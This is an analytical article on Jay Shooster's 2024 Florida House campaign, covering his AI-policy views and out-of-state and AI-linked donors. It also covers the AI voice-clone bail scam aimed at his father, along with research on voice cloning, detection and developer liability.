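# Jay Shooster's 2024 Florida House campaign and views on AI regulation and liability

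## Shooster's career and what the campaign said about AI

Jay Shooster is an American consumer-protection lawyer who ran as a Democrat for the Florida House of Representatives in 2024. He ran in District 91, which covers Boca Raton and Highland Beach, on the coast north of Miami. Shooster called for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), and technology workers in other states gave large sums to his campaign. Five weeks before the vote, he reported that scammers had copied his voice with AI and used it to demand bail money from his father. He lost by nine points to the Republican incumbent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman.

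Voters in Boca Raton probably saw Shooster as a Democrat running on abortion, insurance and guns who also had an interest in AI. Most of what he said in public supports that view. From outside Florida, his campaign can look like an early attempt to put an AI-safety candidate into a state legislature, and there are a few hints of that too. (AI safety means work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophe.)

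### Legal work and the AI fellowship

Shooster grew up in South Florida, studied philosophy and political science at the University of Florida, and earned a law degree from New York University (NYU) in 2016. His early work was in human rights. According to an undated speaker's biography from ARZone, which hosted him for a conversation about animal advocacy, he held a fellowship at NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and was an associate editor of *Just Security*, a publication on national security and human rights law. He had also worked for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organization, and for the Open Society Justice Initiative. "Human-rights lawyer" describes him fairly in those years but only loosely in later ones.

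By then he had also worked for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals. When he met law students in April 2019 for the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program's *Coffee Chat with Jay Shooster* (2019), he was Of Counsel to the Richman Law Group (an ongoing role with a firm, short of partnership) and worked mainly on animal welfare litigation.

Shooster later presented his consumer protection work to voters. The main source on this work is a candidate survey on Ballotpedia's *Jay Shooster*, a page in an online encyclopedia of American elections. Shooster wrote there that he took on major food companies that misled shoppers about the safety and environmental effects of their products and charged inflated prices based on those false claims. He described his clients as environmental, animal welfare and labor rights organizations.

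Consumer law can help lawyers working on animal and environmental causes. They have few direct ways to sue a company over how it treats animals or land. But if the company advertises good treatment and does not deliver it, shoppers have paid extra for something they did not get, which is an ordinary consumer complaint.

Shooster credited his work with the removal of numerous misleading marketing claims, but in the survey he named no company or case. A July 2023 story on the state politics news site Florida Politics, *Jay Shooster says he’s raised nearly $300K in bid for Palm Beach*, repeated the claim and attributed it to his biography. Other people's event notices confirm the kind of law he practiced, but the account of what his suits achieved is his own. He also taught public-interest advocacy as an adjunct professor at Brooklyn Law School, according to a Florida Politics report based on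 the news release announcing his candidacy.

Notices of Shooster's earlier talks concern animals, and the first mentions of AI date from the launch of his campaign in June 2023. By then he held a fellowship in AI policy at the Center for the Future Mind, now called the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, at Florida Atlantic University in Boca Raton. The philosopher Susan Schneider founded and directs the center. The university says the center's interests include how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence, what the self and consciousness are, and how far large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can be trusted as sources of knowledge.

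That is far from drafting state law, although the center does some policy work. Its recent fellows include one for law and society and one for AI and global catastrophic risk. Shooster is not on Florida Atlantic University's recent list of fellows, but that is little evidence about whether he was one in 2023 and 2024. The launch release said he advocated responsible AI regulation there, and Florida Politics repeated this without attribution in October 2024. None of that coverage mentions a paper, a draft bill or testimony. The fellowship is decent evidence that Shooster cared about AI policy more than a year before the scam call gave him a personal reason to, but it is not much evidence of expertise.

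### The district and the opponent

This was Shooster's first bid for elected office, and he picked a seat that either party could win. The district's voters favored Joe Biden by 4.5 points in the 2020 presidential race and the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, by about 9 in 2022. Gossett-Seidman won the seat by 3.5 points that year, taking it from the Democrats, who had long held most of the territory. Florida Politics reported that by late October 2024, 35 percent of the district's voters were Republicans and 32 percent were Democrats.

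A Democrat could not easily portray Gossett-Seidman as an extremist. A former sports journalist, she had served four years on the Highland Beach Town Council. In her first two years in the legislature, she had passed eight bills, including a bipartisan one that unsealed grand jury testimony in the Jeffrey Epstein case. She had also voted against Florida's six-week abortion ban. Shooster instead attacked her for a comment supporting the earlier 15-week ban, which had no exceptions for rape or incest. He also criticized her vote to let people carry concealed guns without a permit and her support for concessions to insurance companies.

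Shooster had no similar line of attack on AI. Florida Politics recorded no position on the subject from Gossett-Seidman, and a candidate gains little by criticizing an opponent for saying nothing. Shooster also did not have to stand out from other Democrats, since neither party held a primary. A contested primary might have given him a reason to talk about AI more, because his interest in it set him apart from other Democrats in Palm Beach County.

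His endorsements came from the local party and its usual allies. Within weeks of the launch, Anne Geggis of Florida Politics reported, five elected Democrats had endorsed him: U.S. Representative Jared Moskowitz, state senators Tina Polsky and Lori Berman, and state representatives Kelly Skidmore and Joe Casello. U.S. Representative Lois Frankel endorsed him in 2024. Florida Politics reported that two Boca Raton City Council members did too, including Andy Thomson, who had lost to Gossett-Seidman in 2022.

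In the Ballotpedia survey, Shooster also listed endorsements from the service workers' union SEIU Florida, the county teachers' association, the regional AFL-CIO, and political committees for Planned Parenthood and the gay-rights group Equality Florida. The *South Florida Sun-Sentinel* endorsed Shooster, while the *Palm Beach Post*, where Gossett-Seidman had once worked, endorsed her. No organization on Shooster's list works on AI, but that may only be because hardly any such groups were endorsing state legislative candidates in 2024, so I would not put much weight on it.

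### The platform

Shooster completed Ballotpedia's candidate survey on September 11, 2024, eight weeks before the election. Ballotpedia publishes the answers largely as candidates submit them, so the survey is better evidence of what he wanted voters to read than of what he would have done in office. Candidates tend to emphasize the subjects they expect will win them votes, and as a first-time candidate Shooster had no voting record to compare with his answers.

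The campaign led with abortion, property insurance and gun violence, in that order. Shooster wrote that the decision to have an abortion belongs to women and their doctors, and promised to work against interference from the legislature. He accused the legislature of giving insurers a billion-dollar bailout and making it easier for them to deny valid claims, while Floridians paid the highest insurance rates in the country. He presented his years of suing companies as his qualification for fixing this, but did not say how he would do it.

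He was more specific about guns. He wanted background checks for purchases, firearm safety courses and a ban on assault weapons, and he opposed lowering the state's minimum age for buying firearms. He also wanted to fund housing, counseling, education and job training to address the causes of crime.

Shooster brought up AI in his next answer, on the areas of public policy he was passionate about. After one sentence on reproductive freedom and the cost of living, he devoted the remaining four to AI. He wrote that he was "also passionate about the regulation of AI in the state of Florida" and cited the fellowship. He wanted the state to deal "proactively" with "potentially transformative technologies like AI" through policies to promote "safe and ethical AI development". He also wrote that Florida's education system should prepare the state to lead in the responsible innovation and deployment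 of AI.

This answer states Shooster's values clearly but proposes almost nothing specific. He named no bill or regulator, and he did not say which AI systems worried him, what harm they might do, or what companies would have to do differently. "Safe" could refer to preventing anything from faulty medical chatbots to human extinction. He also did not mention liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which is a little surprising given his work as a lawyer suing companies. He argued for regulation and liability elsewhere, but a voter who relied on the survey would not have learned that. His answer on insurance, a lead message of his campaign, is nearly as vague.

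The phrase "potentially transformative technologies" could echo "transformative AI", a term people who work on AI safety often use for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. But it is also ordinary campaign English, and someone who had read nothing about AI risk could have written it.

### Was AI safety a central issue?

AI was not central to what Shooster asked people to vote on. His launch statement listed women's rights, public education, property insurance, environmental protection and gun safety as issues Tallahassee was getting wrong. It did not list AI, although the accompanying release mentioned the fellowship. The attack ads and social media posts that Florida Politics described in its pre-election profile were about Gossett-Seidman's record, particularly on abortion and firearms. Shooster told Ballotpedia that the committee he would most like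 to join was the Insurance & Banking Subcommittee.

Most of the longer stories about Shooster do mention the fellowship. The photo caption in the July 2023 fundraising story listed AI alongside consumer protection and animal welfare as expertise he wanted to bring to the legislature. He kept AI in his biography for the whole campaign, which suggests he wasn't trying to avoid the subject. It seems to have been a real interest that he and his advisers did not expect to move many votes.

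The only AI position reported in the pre-election profile is that Florida should "lead the way" in publicly investing in technology, including AI and "alternative proteins", which replace animal products. This does not contradict the survey answer, which also had a line about leading in innovation, since a state can both fund a technology and regulate it. Still, a voter who knew Shooster only from that profile would have taken him for a supporter of the AI industry rather than someone worried about it.

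In public, Shooster gave donors the same message as everyone else. His statement on his first fundraising totals thanked supporters for responding to a message of "pushing back against extremism in Tallahassee". The Capitolist's *Upstart Jay Shooster’s HD91 campaign largely underwritten by out-of-state tech, healthcare dollars* includes a similar release about extremism, even though the early donors included a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Capitolist asked Shooster about the out-of-state money and got no reply. No public record has turned up of what he told such donors in calls, emails or private meetings. It would be unsurprising if he had talked to AI researchers about AI, but that is a guess. The donations cannot confirm it, because people also give to friends, to Democrats in close races and to candidates who share their other causes.

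Animal welfare is the most plausible of those other causes. Shooster had been involved for years in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out with evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Its main causes include both animal welfare and reducing risks from AI, but Shooster's recorded discussions with effective altruists before the campaign were about animals. The ARZone conversation was about the movement's relations with animal advocates. Stanford Law School's *Animal Welfare and EA Impact Litigation w/ Jay Shooster* (2022) was a lunch talk he gave to the school's effective altruism group that May. His membership in the movement therefore does not by itself make him an AI-safety candidate.

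Shooster's answer in the Ballotpedia survey about the legacy he hoped to leave has a trace of effective altruist thinking. He wrote of "finding bipartisan solutions to extremely important and neglected problems" and of causes without a powerful interest group behind them. Effective altruists similarly choose causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people are working on it, and how far extra effort would help. AI risk and the treatment of farmed animals would both meet those criteria, but Shooster named neither. I think he had at least one of them in mind and judged that a general audience in Boca Raton would rather hear about something else. His answer is only weak support for the view that AI was the campaign's central, unstated concern.

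After the election, Shooster spoke to effective altruists again, in a talk to the movement's San Francisco group on an August 23 after the campaign. Dani Habtom's announcement introduced him as "an EA" who had run for the Florida House. The advertised subject was why political donations by effective altruists living in the United States do so much good. The announcement does not mention AI, although several leading AI companies are based in San Francisco and a candidate who had run on AI safety would have had an obvious reason to discuss it there.

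## Who paid for the campaign and how the district voted

Shooster raised almost $1.1 million, more than three times as much as his opponent, in a race where about 97,000 people voted. Much of the early money came in large gifts from people outside Florida, some of whom worked in AI, though the donors' reasons for giving are harder to establish.

### How much he raised

State House candidates in Florida can accept no more than $1,000 from each donor into their campaign accounts. Political committees can also back a candidate and have no such limit, according to WUSF (2026), a public radio station in Tampa. Shooster used both a campaign account and a committee, Future Leaders Florida, from the start, so a donor who wanted to give $10,000 could give it to the committee.

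By July 2023, about a month after the launch, the campaign had reported taking in nearly $300,000. According to Florida Politics, more than $220,000 of that came through the committee and nearly $70,000 through Shooster's campaign account. By the end of September the total had passed $370,000, including $25,000 that Shooster lent the campaign. Fundraising then slowed to about $41,000 in the last quarter of 2023 and $102,000 in the first quarter of 2024. In late August 2024 he opened a second committee, New Future Leaders Florida, and by early October the campaign account and two committees had taken in more than $800,000.

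Rich Pollack of *The Coastal Star*, a local newspaper, reported that Shooster's final totals were almost $1.1 million raised and about $953,000 spent, compared with just over $338,000 raised and $232,000 spent for Gossett-Seidman.

Ballotpedia lists $580,932 in contributions to Shooster but warns that its data may be incomplete. The figure almost certainly leaves out the committees. By April 2024, the campaign account and the first committee had together raised $516,000. If Ballotpedia's figure included the committees, Shooster would have raised only about $65,000 in the last seven months of the race, but he raised several times that.

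The state records also fit this explanation. *Future Leaders Florida*, a page on Transparency USA, which republishes campaign filings, shows $389,198 in contributions to the first committee alone. Adding that to Ballotpedia's figure gives about $970,000. The second committee could have raised the remaining $100,000 or so from its own donors. None of these sources states this explicitly, but the figures are hard to reconcile any other way.

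By early October Shooster had given $175,000 to the Florida Democratic House Campaign Committee, the party's fund for state House races. Pollack's spending total probably includes that gift. If so, Shooster spent about $778,000 on everything else, more than three times what Gossett-Seidman spent. The party may also have used some of the $175,000 to help Shooster.

### Where the donors lived

The Capitolist found that six of the first 49 donations to Future Leaders Florida came from Florida, four of them from people named Shooster. It also reported that all of Jay Shooster's top contributors lived out of state, but Florida Politics found a Boca Raton retiree named Shooster among the $10,000 donors.

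The Capitolist's count covers only the committee, because the first report on Shooster's own campaign account was not due until later that month. The $1,000 limit on gifts to a campaign account pushes larger ones into committees, so The Capitolist was in effect counting large donors and leaving out people who gave small amounts to the campaign.

The overwhelming majority of the individuals who gave to Shooster in April and May 2024 lived in South Florida, according to Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster leads April-May fundraising push for HD 91 with $32K haul*. By October he had reported nearly 1,400 contributions. More than half came from outside the state, though Floridians may still have made hundreds of them. Out-of-state donors probably gave an even larger share of the money, because most of the largest checks came from New York, New Jersey and California.

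Shooster did not answer The Capitolist's questions about this. In press statements, he credited the campaign's message, saying in October 2023 that his vision was "striking a chord with the voters in Palm Beach County". The campaign's two largest contributions that quarter had come from Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The timing also weakens his explanation. Donors began giving to the committee in April 2023, two months before the launch, and its first two reports showed $205,000 in contributions. People who give that early are usually responding to the candidate, or to a friend who vouches for him, rather than to a public message. That is not improper, and The Capitolist did not suggest that any of the gifts broke the law.

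Gossett-Seidman's money was more local than Shooster's, but less of it came from individuals. Florida Politics reported that 20 of the 23 contributions she received in the last quarter of 2023 came from organizations. One was Associated Industries of Florida, a business group that gets most of its funding from six large companies.

### Which donors were giving because of AI?

The two largest early gifts, $20,000 from a nurse practitioner in Brooklyn and $15,000 from a medical practice in New Jersey, had no obvious connection to AI. But Todor Markov, a machine learning researcher at OpenAI, gave $10,000. In the month before October 4, 2024, the two largest contributions came from Californians whom Florida Politics identified as members of the effective altruism movement. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave $8,000, and Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, which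 studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, gave $5,000. Florida Politics had earlier attributed a "not-insignificant portion" of Shooster's funding to the movement, without giving a figure.

It is tempting to call these people AI-safety donors, meaning people who give to a candidate out of concern about AI risk. But campaign finance records do not state motives, and an employer is a poor guide to them. Open Philanthropy funded work on farm animals as well as on AI. OpenAI's employees do not all share its leaders' politics either. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that 16 of them gave a total of $86,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile funding a super PAC that spent millions against Bores. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on federal elections but cannot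 coordinate with candidates.)

In August 2024, Neyman asked effective altruists to support Amish Shah, a Democrat running for Congress in Arizona (Neyman, 2024, *Eric Neyman's Quick takes*). Neyman wanted Shah to win "primarily because of his positions on animal rights", and secondarily to help Democrats take the House. Anyone who knew only where Neyman worked would have wrongly assumed the reason was AI. Shooster was an animal welfare lawyer running as a Democrat in a competitive seat, so similar reasons would have applied to him.

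A donor's own statement, or a gift made through a link set up to show why people were giving, would be better evidence of donors' reasons. In November 2025, Neyman told readers who wanted to support Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind several AI safety bills, to use a particular link so that the campaign would know why they were giving. Neither such a link nor any donor's stated reasons appear in the news coverage of Shooster's race.

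Markov may also have given to another AI-safety cause. *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, lists a Todor Markov who gave $50,000 to a Republican super PAC that favors AI safety rules. His listed employer is now Meta, but the name is unusual and the field is the same, so this is probably the same person. That makes concern about AI a more likely motive for the 2023 gift, though it does not rule out others.

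Shooster's donors had many possible reasons to give besides AI. The Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, the national party body for state legislatures, had made him one of its Spotlight candidates. He received $2,500 from a group that wants to ban assault weapons and $1,000 from the Humane Society Legislative Fund. AI probably mattered to some donors, but there is no good way to estimate how much of the $1.1 million it accounts for.

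### The case for and against such donations

Most published arguments about whether people worried about AI should fund candidates date from after 2024 and concern other races. Shooster later argued in the San Francisco talk that effective altruists should make political donations, but the announcement of the talk does not give his reasoning.

The main argument for donating is that a few sympathetic legislators could matter a great deal and campaigns cost little compared with what is at stake. In December 2025 Neyman estimated that a donation to Bores did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity, or about 10 times for a donor who cared only about preventing an AI takeover. These estimates depend heavily on guesses about how much one member of Congress can change.

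Giving directly to a campaign also has a practical advantage. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* points out that candidates can spend direct gifts on whatever they need most, including staff and events, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Federal law caps direct gifts at $3,500 per election. Florida's looser rules let Shooster's supporters write a $10,000 check to his own committee.

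One objection to funding a candidate is that the candidate may lose. The LessWrong post *coming around to political donations* describes a donor who was reassured that voters had already elected Bores to the state legislature. Shooster had never held office, so his donors would have lacked that reassurance. Even if he had won, he would have been a first-term Democrat in a chamber where Republicans held a supermajority. He could have introduced an AI bill but would have needed Republican votes to pass it, whereas Bores's own party controlled the legislature that passed his law.

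Outside money can also become a campaign issue. Bores's opponents cited his support from Public First, a pro-safety group, to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. The Capitolist's story about Shooster was a much milder case.

Some critics also object to secrecy about donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network, for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. This criticism does not really apply to Shooster, since The Capitolist could count his donors because their names were public. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told WUSF that Florida committees often pass money among themselves to hide where it came from. Shooster's first committee sent $150,000 to his second, but the two have nearly the same name and the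 money can be traced in one step, so the transfer does not look like an attempt to hide anyone.

### Pro-safety spending in Florida in 2026

Two years later, groups that openly campaign for AI safety were spending in the same part of Florida. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $1.48 million of pro-safety money in the state by August 2026, all of it in "FL House District 25". This is a U.S. House seat, not a seat in the Florida House, where Shooster ran. A federal filing, FEC (2026), confirms this and puts the running total at about $1.54 million by August 5.

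The money came from Defending Our Values, the super PAC on Markov's record, which had spent $764,854 supporting Scott Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, and $715,675 opposing another candidate, Daniel Franzese. Singer won the Republican nomination, according to Gillespie (2026) in *Rep. Moskowitz fends off progressive challenger in FL-25 Democratic primary contest*. In November he lost to Jared Moskowitz, one of the first Democrats to endorse Shooster, by about 51.5 percent to 46.4 percent.

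The super PAC Defending Our Values spent more on one congressional primary than Shooster raised in total. But a Florida congressional district has about four times as many people as a state House district, so Shooster had more money per voter than the super PAC spent. The larger difference is that Defending Our Values exists to promote AI safety, while only an unknown share of Shooster's money came from people with that aim.

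The tracker's figure also leaves out the governor's race, because the tracker relies on federal filings. Public First Action began spending to support Republican Byron Donalds in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). The AI industry's super PAC was also backing Donalds.

### The result

Gossett-Seidman won by 52,858 votes to 44,051, a margin of 9.1 percentage points. She had won by about 3.5 points in 2022, when her opponent, Andy Thomson, raised $424,297 and lent his campaign another $30,000. Shooster lost by a wider margin with more than twice the money. He spent about $22 for each vote he received, and she spent about $4.

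She told Pollack that she won because of her legislative record, because of "hard work and knocking on doors", and because she had lived in the area so long that many people knew her. During the campaign, she advertised the $10.3 million in state funding she had brought to Boca Raton and Highland Beach. Pollack's story does not mention AI or out-of-state donors.

The result is very weak evidence of whether Shooster's interest in AI helped or hurt him. Donald Trump carried Florida by 13 points on the same day, up from about 3 in 2020, and most Democrats in competitive districts would have struggled. Shooster campaigned mainly on abortion, insurance and guns, so many voters may not have known his views on AI. His interest in AI may also have brought in money while giving critics something to write about, and the vote total cannot separate those effects. A survey of the district, or a comparison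 with similar Democrats in similar seats, might have separated them.

Even races with far more AI money are hard to interpret. Bores lost his primary in June 2026 by a few thousand votes, and an advocate told Axios that the backlash against the industry's attacks had brought him so close (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in the November elections, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Singer, whom its own Republican affiliate had backed, lost the same night.

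## The voice-clone call to Shooster's father

In late September 2024, scammers phoned Shooster's father, Frank, a 70-year-old retired lawyer, and nearly persuaded him to pay bail for Shooster, who was not in jail. Almost everything on record about the call comes from Shooster's posts on X and a later interview with Frank, which Good News Network published through the news agency SWNS.

### What happened

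Frank was visiting his daughter when he took the call. The caller sounded hysterical, and Frank said he "knew his voice immediately" as Jay's. The caller said he had been in a car accident, had broken his nose and needed 16 stitches. He said he was in police custody because he had failed a breathalyzer test, which he blamed on cough syrup. He begged Frank not to tell anyone.

Moments later a second man came on the line, calling himself Mike Rivers and claiming to be an attorney. He said Jay needed a $35,000 cash bond to avoid several days in jail and told Frank to pay it at a cryptocurrency machine in a Winn-Dixie supermarket. Frank could not see how that was part of the legal process. His daughter then told him that AI voice-cloning scams were on the rise, and he hung up without paying.

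The cloned voice was the main reason the call was convincing, but the story also made it more believable. Panic and a broken nose would both explain a voice that sounded slightly off. The imitation had to last only until "Rivers" took over, and Frank didn't know what Rivers should sound like. The plea for secrecy discouraged him from checking with anyone else. A drunk-driving arrest would also have been a disaster for a candidate five weeks before an election, and Frank said he feared that his son's career and campaign were ruined.

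It is less clear that the scammers knew about the campaign. Shooster said they "did their research", and pointed out that they had not called from his number, which fit the story that he was in jail without his phone. But scammers who had done no research would also have called from a different number.

The interview dates the call to September 28, and no other account gives a date. That date is probably right, because Shooster's first post began with "Today" and Deccan Herald's *In car accident, need $30K* (2024) quoted it on October 2. It still calls for a little caution, because Good News Network also wrongly reported that Shooster was running for Congress.

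### Where the accounts differ

Shooster wrote on the day of the call that the scammers wanted $30,000, while the figure in the interview is $35,000. Frank took the call, and either he or Shooster may have rounded or misremembered the amount.

The accounts also differ on where the scammers got Shooster's voice. He wrote that he had been on local television a few days earlier, with "fifteen seconds of me talking". In the later interview, he said the source was a 15-second campaign ad. An ad that ran on local television would fit both descriptions. The Decoder's *Scammers use 15-second clip to create AI voice clone* refers to a "TV appearance", but another version of the same article refers to a "television interview", which looks like a journalist's paraphrase.

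The most important error is in the OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Scam Targets Florida Family*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents. Its summary describes the parents as "almost paying", but the explanation below it states that the father wired the money, and cites that loss as the reason for classing the event as an incident that caused direct harm. The family's account contradicts the explanation. The OECD labels both passages as AI-generated, so the payment seems to be an AI fabrication. Anyone who uses the database to count losses should check the entries against the news stories.

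### What the family heard and what it inferred

Frank heard a voice that he took for his son's. It is an inference that the voice was an AI clone, and a further inference that the scammers made it from a fifteen-second television clip. The Decoder wrote that Shooster "believes" the scammers "may have used" the clip, but NDTV's *Voice-Cloning Scam* reported as fact that the clip had been enough to create the clone.

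None of the coverage mentions a police report, a forensic check or a recording of the call, without which the caller's voice can't be compared with Jay's. The *Summer Scams Series* from the Florida Attorney General's Office had advised residents the year before to report AI voice scams to local police and federal regulators, but it is unclear whether the Shoosters did.

This matters more because such calls don't need AI. In the traditional "grandparent scam", a sobbing caller claims to be a relative in trouble and relies on fear, a bad line and the victim's guess at who is speaking. In *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, a podcast episode from AARP, the American organization for older people, the host Bob Sullivan introduced the cloned version as a new form of that scam.

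Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got a very similar call more than four years before Frank did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that a crying caller claimed to be his son Brett and said he had hurt a pregnant woman in a car accident and was in custody. Schildhorn then spoke to a fake lawyer and nearly wired $9,000 for bail. Schildhorn (2023) told a Senate committee that he had no doubt the voice was his son's, down to the cadence, and that AI cloning was the only explanation he could think of.

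He may have been right. ABA Journal's *Eckert Seamans lawyer warns about voice fakers after he nearly wired $9K* mentioned researchers who could already make a near-perfect clone from under five seconds of speech. But it also reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had received few complaints about AI voice scams. If Schildhorn's caller was just a good actor, a father's certainty is poor evidence of a clone, and the evidence that Frank heard one is mostly his own certainty.

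### How cloning works and how much audio it takes

Developers train a voice-cloning system on recordings of many speakers, so it can already produce fluent speech before it receives a sample of the voice to be copied. The system then reduces that sample to a list of numbers representing qualities such as pitch and timbre, and generates new speech to match. The user can either type the words, which is called text-to-speech, or speak them and have the system change the sound into the other person's voice, which is called voice conversion. A scammer using voice conversion could cry and sound like the person being copied.

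The sample can be short because it only has to supply what is particular to one voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with an instant cloning service from ElevenLabs, using just two recorded answers from each person. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used clips of public figures that averaged 11.6 seconds. A police officer quoted in ABC7 News' *Fraudsters use voice-cloning AI to scam man out of $25,000* put the minimum at three seconds.

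Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), however, note in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* that ElevenLabs suggests at least 30 minutes of source audio. That is probably advice for getting a high-quality copy, since Barrington and colleagues got convincing results from ElevenLabs with far less. Shooster was right in his more modest claim that fifteen seconds would make a "decent" clone.

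The scammers may not have used those fifteen seconds. Shooster had given talks and interviews for years, and longer recordings of him may well have been online. The main reason to suspect the television clip is that it aired a few days before the call, but that timing could easily be a coincidence.

A cloning tool would have been easy to get. Consumer Reports tested six commercial services and concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. NBC Miami reported that those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked the user to check a box confirming that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing an existing recording from a computer.

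Descript, the sixth service, made users record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami called this somewhat effective because a scammer would have to fake the statement with another company's tool, but IT Brew (2025) reported that it was easy to bypass. Four of the other services required only a checked box, so a scammer would have had little reason to bypass Descript's check.

Consumer Reports published its test six months after the call to Frank, and no one knows what tool his callers used, if any. They would not have needed a commercial service, because several cloning systems are open source and anyone can run them without a company's permission.

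### Could Frank have heard the difference?

Barrington and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Frank's situation. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" for 83 percent of the pairs. The figure was 100 percent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 percent for clips of two people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

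A second group of 300 judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They identified 61 percent of the clones but mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

Clones did worse in Tang and Groh's larger study, with 1,290 listeners. In 41 percent of responses, people judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be different speakers. But they also judged two real recordings of the same person, made on different occasions, to be different speakers 31 percent of the time, so the clones did only about ten points worse.

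Most of these listeners did not know the speakers, and there is little evidence on whether a father would be harder to fool, as one would expect. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants had heard before, and the participants recognized the clone only 37 percent of the time. Familiarity may even make a clone more convincing, because people who know a voice are used to hearing it tired, ill or upset. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which listeners who knew a voice were less likely to mistake one speaker for two.

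None of these experiments used a sobbing voice on a phone line. A phone call loses some of the detail that might expose a fake, and a frightened parent is not listening for flaws. But participants in several of the studies that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed named missing emotion as a sign of a fake, and hysteria would be hard to produce with a clone made from a calm campaign ad. Voice conversion or a human actor would avoid that problem.

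A voice clone is a reasonable guess. By 2024 the tools were cheap and good enough, and a candidate's voice is easy to find. Scammers could have cloned Shooster's voice, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

The listening studies also don't measure how often such calls succeed. The Decoder cited a University College London study in which people failed to recognize AI voices 27 percent of the time, and concluded that in theory one in four scam calls with fake voices could work. But a fake is easier to miss in a scam call than in a listening test, because the victim usually doesn't know to listen for one. The victim also still has to get the money, and Frank kept his $35,000 even though he didn't recognize the fake.

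### How much money such calls take

The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land attributed just over $5 million of the claimed losses, or about 170 payments of $30,000, to "distress scams" like the call to Frank, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency.

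The true figure could be well above or below that. Many victims never report a fraud, and a failed attempt, like the one on Frank, adds nothing to the losses. But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* says the AI total covers complaints that "contained references" to AI. Victims who mention AI may be inferring its use, as Shooster did, with no more proof than he had.

The FTC (2026) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20 percent in a year. These figures cover every kind of impersonation, including text messages about unpaid road tolls, so the rise is not evidence that voice cloning is spreading.

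### Did the warnings work?

Shooster had given presentations about "this exact sort of scam", posted about it online and talked to his family about it. "They still almost fell for it," he wrote, and he took this as a sign of how effective the scams are. Frank believed the voice despite his legal career and his son's warnings, which is evidence against relying on warnings alone.

But a warning did help in the end, because Frank's daughter knew about these scams, perhaps from her brother. She also hadn't just heard what sounded like him crying. Frank was already suspicious of the cryptocurrency machine, and she explained that the call was a scam. If he had been home alone, he might have gone to Winn-Dixie.

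Better listening did not protect Shooster's father, and it probably would not protect many others. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on 1,768 people who played an online game of spotting fake voices, which gave the right answer after every round. Accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent among people who had played more than fifteen, then leveled off.

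Players caught fakes about as often as in a similar 2021 study, but they accepted 64 percent of genuine clips as real, down from 73 percent. Shooster had worried about this kind of distrust in his posts, writing that people in real emergencies would now have to prove who they were.

People tend to detect these calls through clues other than the sound of the voice. Frank balked at the method of payment. Schildhorn learned the call was fake when his son called him on video. One person who replied to Shooster on X said his father had caught a fake grandson because the caller used the name "grandpa", which his real grandson never did.

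The usual advice is for families to agree on a safe word. The marketing professor interviewed in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) recommends this because a familiar voice lowers people's defenses, and police officers gave CBS News much the same advice. A safe word works equally well against a voice clone and an actor, so the family doesn't have to work out which one is calling. However, a relative who really has just crashed a car must remember the word.

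## Shooster's case for regulation and developer liability

Shooster's public case for regulating AI companies is only a few sentences long, and part of it is known only from paraphrases in news reports. According to Deccan Herald, he said in his posts about the call to his father that it was time for better AI regulation to stop such scammers. NDTV gave much the same account. The Decoder wrote that he wanted tighter regulation of the AI industry, which is a broader demand.

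He was more specific in the interview that Good News Network published by mid-October 2024. He said AI companies "must be held accountable if their products are misused" and called for authentication before a tool clones anyone's voice. No other statement from him on liability has turned up, nor has an op-ed, forum post or comment on SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of that year, or any other named bill.

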